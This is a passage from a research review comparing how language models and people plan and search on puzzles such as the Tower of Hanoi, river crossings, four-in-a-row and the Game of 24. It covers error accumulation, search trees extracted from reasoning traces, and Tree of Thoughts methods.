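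Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models nearly always got it right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely.

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argued that errors accumulate over long solutions. A model that gets 99.99 percent of its moves right will complete the 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44 percent of the time. They argued that such a model fails at carrying out the solution, not at reasoning.

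The objection about impossible crossings is correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) confirms that a three-person boat can get at most five pairs across. But the models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

The output limit matters only for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, and the revised version also leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. Lawsen estimates that eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, a small part of the limit. The models made their first wrong move at that size after about 40 or 50 moves, long before they could have reached the limit. Cutting an answer short also doesn't produce an illegal move. The program shows that the models knew the method, which appears in many textbooks, but not that they could carry it out.

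Accumulating errors are a better explanation, but the error rate in Khan and colleagues' example is too low. At their 99.99 percent accuracy per move, a model would finish the eight-disk puzzle 97 percent of the time. A model would have to get about one move in 45 wrong to make its first mistake at around move 45. At that rate, it would finish the 31-move puzzle only between half and two thirds of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it. The chance of a mistake on each move must therefore rise as the puzzle gets bigger or the answer gets longer.

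Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. This result fits neither a failure of search nor a simple accumulation of errors, because the first 50 moves are the same in both puzzles. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10, since the top ten disks have to reach peg C before either of the larger two can move. The model may have approached the puzzle differently when the prompt described a larger one, or 25 attempts may have been too few to give a steady average.

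### What happens when the model can see the board

If models lose track of the disks, showing them the position after every move should help. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that tracked the position, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time. The models' performance collapsed at even fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They went in loops, often repeating what they had done before when they returned to an earlier position.

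This is evidence against the idea that the models lose track only of where the disks are. But a solver using means-ends analysis also has to keep track of a stack of subgoals, up to eight deep with eight disks, and the board doesn't show which one comes next. The study also tested only two models, neither with reasoning switched on, and ran each test once.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried something similar with a stronger reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, running into trouble at only four disks. The copies rarely broke a rule, but they moved disks back and forth without making progress.

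Dividing the work more carefully does succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call proposed a single move, and the system repeated the call until one answer had a clear enough lead over the others, discarding answers that showed signs of confusion. The models in Su's experiment also made one move at a time, but they worked from the whole history of the game and nothing caught their mistakes. The million-move result shows that the single steps are easy and that errors need not accumulate if the system removes them as they occur.

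### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, set out to measure how errors grow with the length of a solution. In their main test, the solver has to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 numbers into another by swapping neighbors. For example, three swaps put 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 in order:

3 1 4 2 5 → 1 3 4 2 5 → 1 3 2 4 5 → 1 2 3 4 5

The shortest solutions take between 1 and 60 swaps, and a simple program finds one in less than a tenth of a second. Twelve models attempted 5,000 problems in each of the main conditions. They included GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1 and the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The prompt included an instruction to write down the full arrangement after every swap.

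A solver can reach the target order without searching, even though sixteen numbers have about 21 trillion arrangements. Swapping any two neighbors that are in the wrong order relative to the target brings the solution exactly one move closer, so hill climbing never fails. A solver who notices this only has to keep the list accurate.

These are the results for problems that needed more than 20 swaps:

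| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model works alone | 17–42% |
| Prompt gives the length of the shortest solution | 4–7 points higher |
| Prompt encourages longer reasoning | About 1 point higher |
| Model trained on 5,000 worked solutions (Llama 3.1 8B only) | About 1 point higher |
| Model can call a search program | 76–94% |

GPT-4o shows how quickly accuracy fell as the solutions got longer:

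| Swaps in shortest solution | Alone | With the search program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 88% | 94% |
| 11–20 | 65% | 94% |
| 21–30 | 43% | 92% |
| 31–40 | 26% | 89% |
| 41–50 | 14% | 87% |
| More than 50 | 7% | 82% |

Guo and colleagues define the deterministic horizon as the depth at which accuracy drops below 50 percent. For the twelve models, it was between 19 and 31 swaps.

Their explanation is that the chance of a mistake rises with every step. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of an error at step i as roughly 0.02 + 0.001i, or about 2 percent at the start and 5 percent by step 30. Together, these chances give at most a 35 percent probability of getting through 30 steps without a mistake, and GPT-4o's actual accuracy was 34 percent. With a constant 2 percent error rate, the probability would be about 55 percent. The close match isn't independent confirmation, because they chose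 the numbers to fit these results, but a constant error rate fitted significantly worse.

Errors also led to more errors. A model went wrong on 3 percent of steps after a correct one and on 9 percent after a mistake. In a sample of 2,847 failed traces, the most common problem was putting a number in the wrong place, which happened in 35 percent. In one example, the model correctly reached 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 and then tried to swap the 3 and the 4. It wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 instead of 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, and the mistake carried over into the next step. In another 27 percent of traces, the model applied a move incorrectly, and in 21 percent it announced success too early. It got stuck in a loop, the failure one would expect from a poor search, in only 11 percent.

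The study's other tests provide the strongest evidence that tracking alone can cause failure. In one, the model follows a simple machine through a given series of inputs and reports the machine's final state. In another, it reads a short Python program and works out the values of the variables. Neither test requires the model to make choices, yet GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps for the machine and 19 for the program, close to the 22 for the swapping puzzle.

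Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. They argue that as a trace grows, attention spreads over more of it and picks out the current state less clearly. Accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out, but both change as the trace gets longer, and they estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about a tenth of the growth in errors. The evidence for their claim that training cannot remove the limit comes from one small model. The longer puzzles also used longer lists, so there was more to track at each step. In addition, the limit of 8,192 tokens on visible text may have cut off some of the longest answers.

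### Handing exact work to a program

Guo and colleagues conclude that a model should leave long, exact calculations to a program, but decide for itself which program to call and how to interpret the result. The search program did better at every depth. For ten steps or fewer, they say, calling it may not be worth the trouble unless a single mistake would be serious. For 95 percent reliability instead of 50, GPT-4o's horizon is between two and three steps by their formula.

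Even with the program, the models failed on 6 to 24 percent of the harder problems, mostly because they copied the problem or the answer incorrectly. The program was always right, so the experiment shows the most that such help can achieve.

In Khan and colleagues' river-crossing tests, models that could run code still had to choose a method and check the result. Without tools, o4-mini failed to take five pairs across in a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. When they could run Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o wrote a breadth-first search and solved this puzzle. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o decided that a full search was too large, wrote a program around a faulty plan and gave the result without noticing the fault. o4-mini's program tested its plan, and when the plan failed, the model switched to one that worked.

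Shojaee and colleagues object that tools defeat the purpose of the test, as a calculator would in an exam on integration by hand. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only needs the answer, but success with tools cannot show why models fail without them, because a search program both finds the route and keeps track of the state.

### Varying length and branching separately

If reasoning models are bad at searching, they should fail on short puzzles with misleading choices and succeed on long ones that need no choices. If they are bad at keeping track of the state, the reverse should happen. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues provide the best test because they gave the same model the Tower of Hanoi and a range of solvable river crossings, with ten attempts at each.

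| Puzzle | If search is the weakness | If tracking is the weakness | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-disk Tower, 255 moves | Succeeds | Fails | Failed |
| 100 pairs, boat for four, about 200 crossings | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeded |
| Three pairs, boat for two, 11 crossings | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeded |
| Five pairs, boat for three | Fails | Succeeds | Did worst of all the crossings |

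Neither explanation fits every row. The 100-pair crossing is weaker evidence against the tracking explanation than it seems, because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Nobody is separated from their agent, and the solver only has to remember how many pairs are across. On the Tower, the solver has to remember where eight disks are. How much a solver must keep track of at each step seems to matter more than the number of steps.

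The five-pair crossing is the clearest sign of a search failure. With a boat that holds four, the routine works for these ten people, and Gemini had little trouble with crossings of that kind at any size. With a boat that holds three, there are just as many people to keep track of, but the routine no longer works and few routes are left. Mammen and Hogg's puzzles were also hardest when the constraints left very few solutions.

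The evidence therefore supports both explanations, for different puzzles. Models failed at the Tower even when given the algorithm, which leaves no search to do, and they also failed when following a machine that gave them no choices to make. *SokoBench* (2026) comes closest to varying length alone. It uses Sokoban puzzles in a narrow corridor, which offer almost no choices, and reports that reasoning models still find them challenging. But difficulty keeping track of the state cannot explain why a smaller boat makes the same crossing so much harder. The evidence on branching is weaker, since it comes mainly from one model with ten attempts per crossing, and a smaller boat changes the number of routes as well as the number of moves available.

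## How does the search that models write out compare with human planning?

Researchers have also tried to measure the search itself, meaning how far ahead a solver looks and which branches it drops. People search in their heads, so researchers have to infer the search from their moves. Reasoning models write down much of their search, but the text is good evidence about a choice only if the choice depends on the text.

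### How far ahead people look

Much of this work uses four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four pieces in a line wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 12 million billion positions in which the game is still going, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*.

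In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues estimated how many moves ahead people plan in this game. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, adapted the method for language models. It relies on a simulated player that works roughly like this:

1. It imagines its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its next moves and so on, which produces a search tree.
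2. It scores the positions at the tips of the tree. Its own pieces add to the score if they are near the center or stand two or three in a row, and the opponent's pieces subtract from it.
3. It carries the scores back toward the first move. Where the opponent is to move, it assumes the reply that is worst for itself, and where it is to move, it assumes its own best move.
4. It plays the first move with the best resulting score.

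The researchers adjust the simulated player until its moves resemble a real person's as closely as possible, then use its planning depth as an estimate of the person's. The estimates for people ranged from four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and rose with expertise.

A player's moves can reveal how far ahead they look. In a made-up example, the position scores 5 right after move A but −4 after the opponent's best reply. Move B scores 2, and the best reply lowers it to 1. A player who judges the position right after each move will choose A, and one who considers the replies will choose B. Van Opheusden's group found that a simulated player that searches predicted people's moves consistently better than one that looks only at the next position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* reports that the searching player describes people's moves well both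 in the laboratory and online.

The estimate of search depth still depends on how closely the simulated player matches people. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that such models assume people build search trees of hundreds of positions, while memory experiments suggest that people can hold only between a few bits and a few tens of bits at a time. People may choose moves as though they had searched five moves deep without storing anything like the simulation's tree.

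Planning depth also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes eight groups of puzzles that required a minimum planning depth of one to eight. The researchers compared people's moves before their first backtrack with those of planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. In each group, the planner that most often matched people best looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required.

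### Branches that people refuse to explore

People also keep a search small by dropping branches. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) studied when people do this, using a task with six boxes on a screen and two keys. Each key moved the player from the current box to a particular other box and added or subtracted points. Players had to make two to eight moves and finish with as many points as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences. In half of the trials, players had to choose the whole sequence before making any move.

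A few of the moves lost players a large number of points: 140 in one group, 100 in another and 70 in the third. In the 140-point group, a sequence that avoided the large loss always scored as well as any that included it, so players could save effort by ignoring everything beyond a large loss without lowering their scores. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes ran through the loss to a gain of 140 points. These players also ignored what lay beyond the loss, although doing so lowered their scores.

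Players' behavior depended on how much there was to search. In a three-move problem, they could accept a loss that led to a reward later. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss. People seem to make such counterintuitive moves mainly when they can see the reward from their current position.

A simulated planner that considered every sequence agreed with 77 percent of people's choices, where guessing would give 50. Huys and colleagues then gave the planner a chance of stopping its search at any point and a separate chance of stopping after a large loss. They also made it favor boxes that had usually led to good results. This version agreed with 91 percent of choices, and the tendency to stop at large losses remained after the researchers accounted for people disliking losses more than they like gains. The preference for boxes with good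 past results explains an odd mistake. Entering one box lost players 20 points but usually led to the large gain. With only one move left, players could no longer collect that gain, but they still entered the box about 40 percent of the time instead of gaining 20 points elsewhere.

Huys and colleagues concluded that this pruning is a reflex, like flinching, because it persisted when it did harm.

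### The price of thinking

Other researchers see the limits of planning as a sensible tradeoff. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), by Frederick Callaway and colleagues, belongs to a family of theories that weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes. Suppose thinking one step further would change a player's move one time in ten, and each change would gain five points. The extra step then gains half a point on average, and a sensible player takes it only if that gain is worth the time and effort. On this view, a shallow search can be the best choice for a person who finds thinking slow or effortful.

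Cheyette and colleagues agree that people manage their thinking, but explain this by a definite limit on memory instead of an abstract penalty on thinking. They tested this with Minesweeper, in which numbers on a grid show how many mines the neighboring squares hide. In their first experiment, they told people which square to judge next and gave the right answer after each judgment. Some people could see the earlier answers on the board, while others had to remember them. Both groups were equally accurate at first, but the second group became less accurate as the game went on. People were also less accurate at the start when the order of squares demanded more memory at that point.

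In a second experiment, 55 people chose their own order and could see only a three-by-three window of the board, which they moved with the mouse. Cheyette and colleagues compared their behavior with a simulated solver that works on one small part of the board, adding clues until the remaining possibilities are about to exceed its memory, and then starts on another part. The solver matched people best with 13.8 bits of memory. That is little more than the 10.8 bits needed, by the researchers' measure, to remember the four places where one mine can lie among four hidden squares. Of the four versions they tried, the solver with unlimited memory matched people worst.

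### People playing a game for the first time

Someone who has just read the rules of a game can't have an expert's planning habits. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied such beginners with 121 variants of tic-tac-toe. The games differed in board size, in how many pieces in a row a player needs, and sometimes in more unusual rules, such as making the first player to complete a row lose.

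Collins and colleagues compared people with a simulated beginner that looks one step ahead. The beginner scores each possible move by how much the move advances the player's own row or blocks the opponent's, and usually picks the best one. To judge a game as a whole, it plays about six quick simulated games against itself. They call this way of thinking fast, because it simulates few games, and flat, because the search is shallow.

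In one study, 238 people judged from the rules alone how a game would probably end. The simulated beginner explained 81 percent of the variation in their average estimates. That is about the most any model could explain, since one half of the participants' estimates explained 82 percent of the variation in the other half's. A simulated expert that searched about five moves deep explained only 65 percent, although it evaluated about 500 times as many positions.

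In 1,808 matches, 302 people each played several games once, and the one-step player also predicted their moves better than the expert or a random player did. It was the best of the three in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which everybody already knew, and games in which completing a row loses. Late in a game, players that looked further ahead predicted people's moves about as well as the one-step player did. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to think further ahead when fewer legal moves remain, which would mean that branching affects how deeply people plan.

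All these games were of a familiar kind, so people already had some idea of what a good move looks like. How flat their thinking would be in a completely unfamiliar game is an open question.

### Search trees taken from reasoning traces

Chen and colleagues used four-in-a-row to compare language models with these findings, partly because training text probably contains much less about it than about chess or Go, which makes it harder for a model to play from memory. Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. The developers of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of the models' reasoning, so the analysis covers the other 14, with 9,696 complete traces from 1,092 games. Most of these models date from 2025.

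GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree containing only the moves explicitly considered in it. A person did the same by hand for 140 traces. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6 percent of cases and were identical in 75 percent. When they weren't identical, they typically differed by a single move.

The trees were shallow. Their greatest depth averaged 1.78 moves, less than the model's own move plus one reply, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The same was true of GPT-OSS-120B at two settings that differed only in how much it reasoned. The advantage came from breadth, the number of different first moves a model considered. Among models of equal breadth, those that looked deeper won no more often. This result is less certain than the link between tree size and wins, because there were only 14 models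 and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

To find out which parts of a tree affected the move, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting it. All of them score positions in the same way and differ only in which positions they score. In the example with moves A and B, they would favor these moves:

| Rule | What it scores | Favored move |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | The ends of all the lines in the trace, carried back to the first move | B |
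| Myopic | Only the position right after each first move in the trace | A |
| Discount | A mixture, with weight γ on the deeper positions and 1 − γ on the nearer one | B if γ is above 0.375, otherwise A |
| No tree | The position after every legal move, whether or not the trace considers it | A, or a move the trace never considers |

The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right in 1,236 cases and the full-tree rule in 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model, so adding weight to deeper positions did not improve the predictions. Van Opheusden's group had found the opposite in people.

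A poor scoring formula could produce this result by misjudging deep positions. Chen and colleagues checked by fitting a more general formula that makes no assumption about which patterns matter. The myopic rule still fit best for every model, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Some models may therefore make a little use of what they find at deeper positions.

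The more successful models gave more weight to the opponent's threats. The opponent moves next, so a player who treats three opposing pieces in a row as urgent gets much of the benefit of looking one move further ahead without doing the extra search.

### Deleting parts of the search

A rule can predict a choice without describing what caused it, so Chen and colleagues looked for causes by editing the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 first sorted the paragraphs in the traces by the branch they belonged to and by how far ahead their moves were. The researchers then cut out passages, gave each model its own edited trace, and made it choose a move immediately.

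For comparison, they also made the same cuts in the largest branch that the model did not choose. The table gives the share of moves that changed and lists the three models in the same order throughout.

| Text missing from the trace | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but with the first-step paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
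| The same, but with the paragraphs on the opponent's replies restored as well | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1 percent of moves, so the models were not just copying a sentence that announced the answer. The branch of the chosen move did affect what they played, but restoring only the paragraphs that mention no move beyond the first recovered nearly all of this effect. Restoring the opponent's replies as well added almost nothing.

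The deletions show that a model can get from its trace to its move without the deeper paragraphs, but those paragraphs may still have influenced the verdicts that came after them. A paragraph that concludes "this square looks strong" mentions only a first move, so it counts as a first-step paragraph even if the model wrote it after working through several replies. The comparison of the four rules is some evidence against this influence, because if the verdicts had reflected the deeper search, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did.

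Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons why models write out a search but make so little use of it. The network may be bad at carrying values back through a long text, or it may have learned another way of judging moves. Giving its own predictions little weight may also be justified, because a model that tracks the state badly may predict the wrong board, and evaluating the wrong board is worse than not evaluating one at all.

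### How far the comparison holds

Chen and colleagues say their study is limited because it covers only one game and compares search trees inferred for people with trees read from the text that models wrote.

This second difference could exaggerate the gap in depth. A language model can do some search in a single pass without writing anything, as GPT-5.4 did on paths of up to seven steps, and a tree built from its written text leaves that search out. The inferred human trees may also be larger than anything people hold in mind, if Cheyette and colleagues are right.

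The comparison also depends on how experienced the people are. The four-to-six-move estimate comes from people who had played the game before. Beginners in Collins's study looked about one step ahead, and the models in effect did the same. The models still differ from beginners in that they write out lines of play that do not affect their move. Chen and colleagues argue that people keep their thinking shallow in a new game because thinking takes effort, while a model has no such effort to save and so has no reason to leave those lines out.

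### Going back to the same path

A broad search helps only if its branches differ. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LongReasonArena*, asked models to work through programming exercises step by step without running code. In one exercise, Word Search, the solver has to find a word in a grid of letters by moving between neighboring squares without using a square twice. This requires only depth-first search.

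QwQ, a reasoning model from 2025, had more trouble as the word got longer, and struggled once it reached about 20 letters. On average it found 4.9 distinct paths, counting runs of at least three squares that matched the start of the word. Ding and colleagues don't say how many such paths a grid contained, so the number is hard to judge. A more informative example comes from one trace, in which the model repeatedly followed the same two paths from the same starting square, wrote that it would try another route, and then took one of the two again.

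The pattern also appeared beyond this exercise. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 read the traces behind QwQ's wrong answers across the whole test. It found that 89 percent contained a backtracking failure, in which the model explored too few alternatives or kept checking the same thing, and 71 percent contained a failure to find or remember earlier information. These figures are high partly because the categories are broad. On the easiest level, traces that ended in a wrong answer were much longer than those that ended in a right one. They also switched back and forth between wrong results about once on average, compared with 0.2 times for traces that ended in a right answer.

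People return to old positions too, as the Rush Hour players did on the boards they found hard. Ding and colleagues did not test people on Word Search, so we don't know whether people repeat themselves less there. Seven computer science students did try 20 of the easiest exercises. They got 75 percent right and took about four minutes on each. They could look up solution methods but could not run a program to solve the whole problem.

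Models stronger than QwQ also lost accuracy as the exercises got longer. GPT-5 scored 84 percent on the shortest exercises, 48 percent on the middle group and 28 percent on the longest, a drop of about 26 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of steps. These scores somewhat understate the abilities of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because Ding and colleagues had removed the exercises that either model could solve reliably.

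### The first solution that a search reaches

The order of a search matters as well as its breadth, particularly when a problem has several solutions. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal need separate appointments at one, two and three o'clock, and Cal can't come at three. Four timetables work. A solver who takes people in alphabetical order and tries the earliest time first puts Ann at one and Bea at two, which leaves only three o'clock for Cal. The solver then has to move Bea to three and give Cal two o'clock. A solver who starts with Cal, who has the fewest options, puts Cal at one, Ann at two and Bea at three without having to move anyone.

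In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six open-weight models puzzles of this kind with two to six solutions, and each model answered each puzzle 32 times. Each model kept returning to one solution, often the same one as other models. On the more abstract puzzles, any two models favored the same solution in 63 to 91 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent expected by chance.

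The researchers then wrote down predictions for new puzzles before any model saw them. Where searching by fewest options and searching by name order lead to different solutions, the three main models gave the fewest-options solution in 42 to 48 percent of answers and the name-order solution in 11 to 16 percent. When the researchers reversed the order in which the puzzle listed the possible values, the models' most common solution changed to match.

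When added facts left only one solution, the main models found it 95 to 100 percent of the time, even if they had almost never given it without those facts. Asking a model to pick a solution at random hardly changed how varied its answers were, but shuffling the puzzle's names and facts made them much more varied.

People solving DONALD + GERALD also dealt first with whatever had the fewest options, so this part of the search seems quite similar in models and people. People's solutions may be more varied, though. Hou and Tang cite a 2026 study by Zihao Wang and colleagues, in which models' solutions to puzzles with three to eight answers varied less than people's and were more alike from one model to the next.

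Hou and Tang stress that their rule predicts answers and does not describe the computation inside the model. The search orders they tried account for about half to four fifths of the pattern of answers, depending on the model. The rule also changes with the task. When scheduling meetings, five of the six models favored the earliest possible time, and shuffling the text did not make their answers more varied.

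### Thinking aloud, on the same problems

The most direct comparison comes from *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 written reasoning traces from 15 models on the same problems. The problems ranged from word problems with one right answer to open-ended cases. GPT-4.1 marked where each transcript showed any of 28 features of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backward from the goal.

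Nearly every feature turned up in both groups. The scores below run from 0 for absent to about 2 for clearly present, adjusted for the length of the text:

| Feature | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Working backward from the goal | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
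| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually incoherent too. The models' reasoning was almost as coherent in wrong answers as in right ones, so a reader would find their failures harder to spot. The models did much less checking, however, when they were wrong.

Backtracking was associated with right answers for the models here, but in Li and colleagues' much larger collection of model traces it was associated with wrong answers on problems with a fixed procedure. Counting how often a solver goes back doesn't show whether it then tries something new or, like QwQ in the letter grid, tries the same thing again.

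When a problem had no clear procedure or checkable answer, people also spoke more about their goals and the limits of what they knew, while models wrote less about both. People who think aloud tend to leave out steps that come easily to them, which lowers their scores on many features, so the results where people scored higher are more convincing.

In the larger collection, the models also tended to start deriving steps too soon. They began by deriving one step from the next in 36 percent of traces on problems with a fixed procedure and 45 percent on diagnosis problems. Successful traces more often began by identifying the relevant facts. Li and colleagues turned the typical order of successful traces into written instructions and placed them before new problems. The five strongest models gained 5.3 percentage points on average, and 9.7 on ill-structured problems, whereas the five weakest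 lost 3.6.

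## Does giving a language model a search procedure repair its failures?

The search that reasoning models write out is shallow and sometimes repetitive. If that is why they fail, they should do better when an ordinary program manages the search for them. As the swapping experiment showed, a program that knows the rules can solve a small puzzle by itself, but this leaves the model little to do except copy out the problem and the answer. Experiments are more informative when the model suggests steps and judges how promising they are, while the program records the search and decides where to look next.

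### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. One of its tests was the Game of 24, in which the solver has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the solver can make (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each "thought" is a short passage of text that takes one step, which here means replacing two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. With three suggestions per step, as in the illustration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method works like this:

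1. Propose. The program asks the model for three possible steps. The model might suggest 10 − 4, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, or 13 − 9, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. Evaluate. The program asks the model whether each set of remaining numbers can still make 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The first two sets can, and the third can't.
3. Keep or drop. The program keeps the sets with the best ratings and returns to step 1 with each of them.
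4. Backtrack. If a branch leads nowhere, the program goes back to an earlier state and tries another.

GPT-4 solved 4 percent of the puzzles when it wrote out a single chain of steps and 74 percent with Tree of Thoughts. The search account predicts this improvement for a solver that takes sensible steps but never goes back. Tree of Thoughts needs several suggestions and several ratings at every step, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counted the resulting heavy use of computing power as the method's drawback.

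*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) translates the method and its successors into the vocabulary of heuristic search and shows that the Game of 24 version does not backtrack. It works through the tree in layers, keeps a fixed number of states in each and never returns to one it has dropped. The number of states therefore grows only in proportion to the depth, but wrongly judging a single state impossible can lose the solution for good. The version for crosswords searches depth-first and does backtrack.

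Sharon also describes how a language model differs from the parts of a classical search program that it replaces:

- A classical program lists every legal move. A model suggests a few, and may suggest different ones if asked again, so the right move may never enter the search.
- A classical heuristic usually estimates how many moves remain. A model's rating is closer to a guess about the chance of success, so the usual guarantees of finding a shortest solution do not apply.
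- A classical program stores the state itself. Tree of Thoughts stores the text of the steps so far, and two different texts can lead to the same state without the program noticing.

Because of this last difference, the model still has to track the state. If it gets the state wrong at one step, every branch from that step starts with the error.

Search results also depend on the quality of the steps the model proposes. According to *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), larger models are better at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad. So some of a larger model's advantage comes from what it already knows before any search begins.

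### Pruning by novelty

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, tried to reduce the computation that search requires with an idea from classical planning. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest set of facts that are true together for the first time. If a red block is on the table for the first time, the state has a novelty of 1. If every fact has been true before but some pair has not been true together, the novelty is 2. The program discards states whose novelty is above a chosen limit. In the Game of 24, whose search trees have 3,698 states on average, no puzzle needed a limit above 3, and a program could discard 88 percent of the states.

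Hamm and Ajanovic replaced this calculation with a prompt asking the model whether each state was new compared with a list of earlier ones. They tested a small open model, Qwen3 14B, on 50 problems of each kind. The table shows the number solved and the average number of tokens per problem for depth-first search with reasoning switched on.

| Problems | Tree of Thoughts | With novelty pruning |
|---|---|---|
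| Blocks World, up to eight moves | 47 solved, 330,000 tokens | 42 solved, 18,000 tokens |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 47 solved, 69,000 tokens | 48 solved, 9,000 tokens |
| Competition mathematics | 38 solved, 9,000 tokens | 42 solved, 10,000 tokens |

Pruning made the search far cheaper on both planning tasks, and made little difference in mathematics, where the extra questions cost about as much as they saved. (The breadth-first results are harder to use, because the figures without pruning are identical for Blocks World and mathematics, which is probably a copying mistake.)

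The model recognized repeated states in 50 of 50 tests, but it was right at most once in 50 when a state was not a repeat and the novelty measure would still have discarded it. The savings therefore came from discarding repeats rather than from judging novelty. The breadth-first solver also discards repeats on the Tower of Hanoi, while QwQ failed to do so in the letter grid.

Search did not help when the model got the rules wrong. Tree of Thoughts solved no Blocks World problems until Hamm and Ajanovic added an example explaining that a block on top of another has to be "unstacked", not "picked up". With reasoning switched off and a less suitable set of prompts, pruning raised token use from 438,000 to more than a million and reduced the number of problems solved from seven to five.

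With reasoning on and no search program, Qwen3 solved 23 of 50 Blocks World problems, though these seem not to have been limited to eight moves. GPT-5 solved all of them without search. Search therefore made up for some of a small model's weakness on short problems, but these problems were too easy to show whether search would help a stronger model.

### Step-by-step search against reasoning models

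*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) compares small models with a search procedure to a larger reasoning model without one. The questions ask whether a statement is true, but leave out an everyday fact that the answer depends on, such as that a professor is a teacher. The model suggests these facts one at a time, and a logic program checks whether the answer now follows. If it doesn't, the program gives priority to the facts that leave the fewest possibilities open, continues several lines of reasoning, and finally takes a vote among the lines that reached an answer.

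On one set of logic questions, Llama 3 8B answered 68 percent correctly with a single chain of steps, 71 percent with a vote among 20 chains, and 82 percent with the search. GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model with about fifteen times as many parameters, also scored 82 percent with a vote among its own answers. Llama 3.3 70B reached 88 percent with the search.

Part of this gain comes from the logic program rather than the search. An earlier method that used such a program without choosing facts for their usefulness already scored 78 percent with the 8B model. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Cotnareanu and colleagues add that their procedure is difficult to use with reasoning models, which sketch a whole argument in loosely organized text without clear steps that a program can compare.

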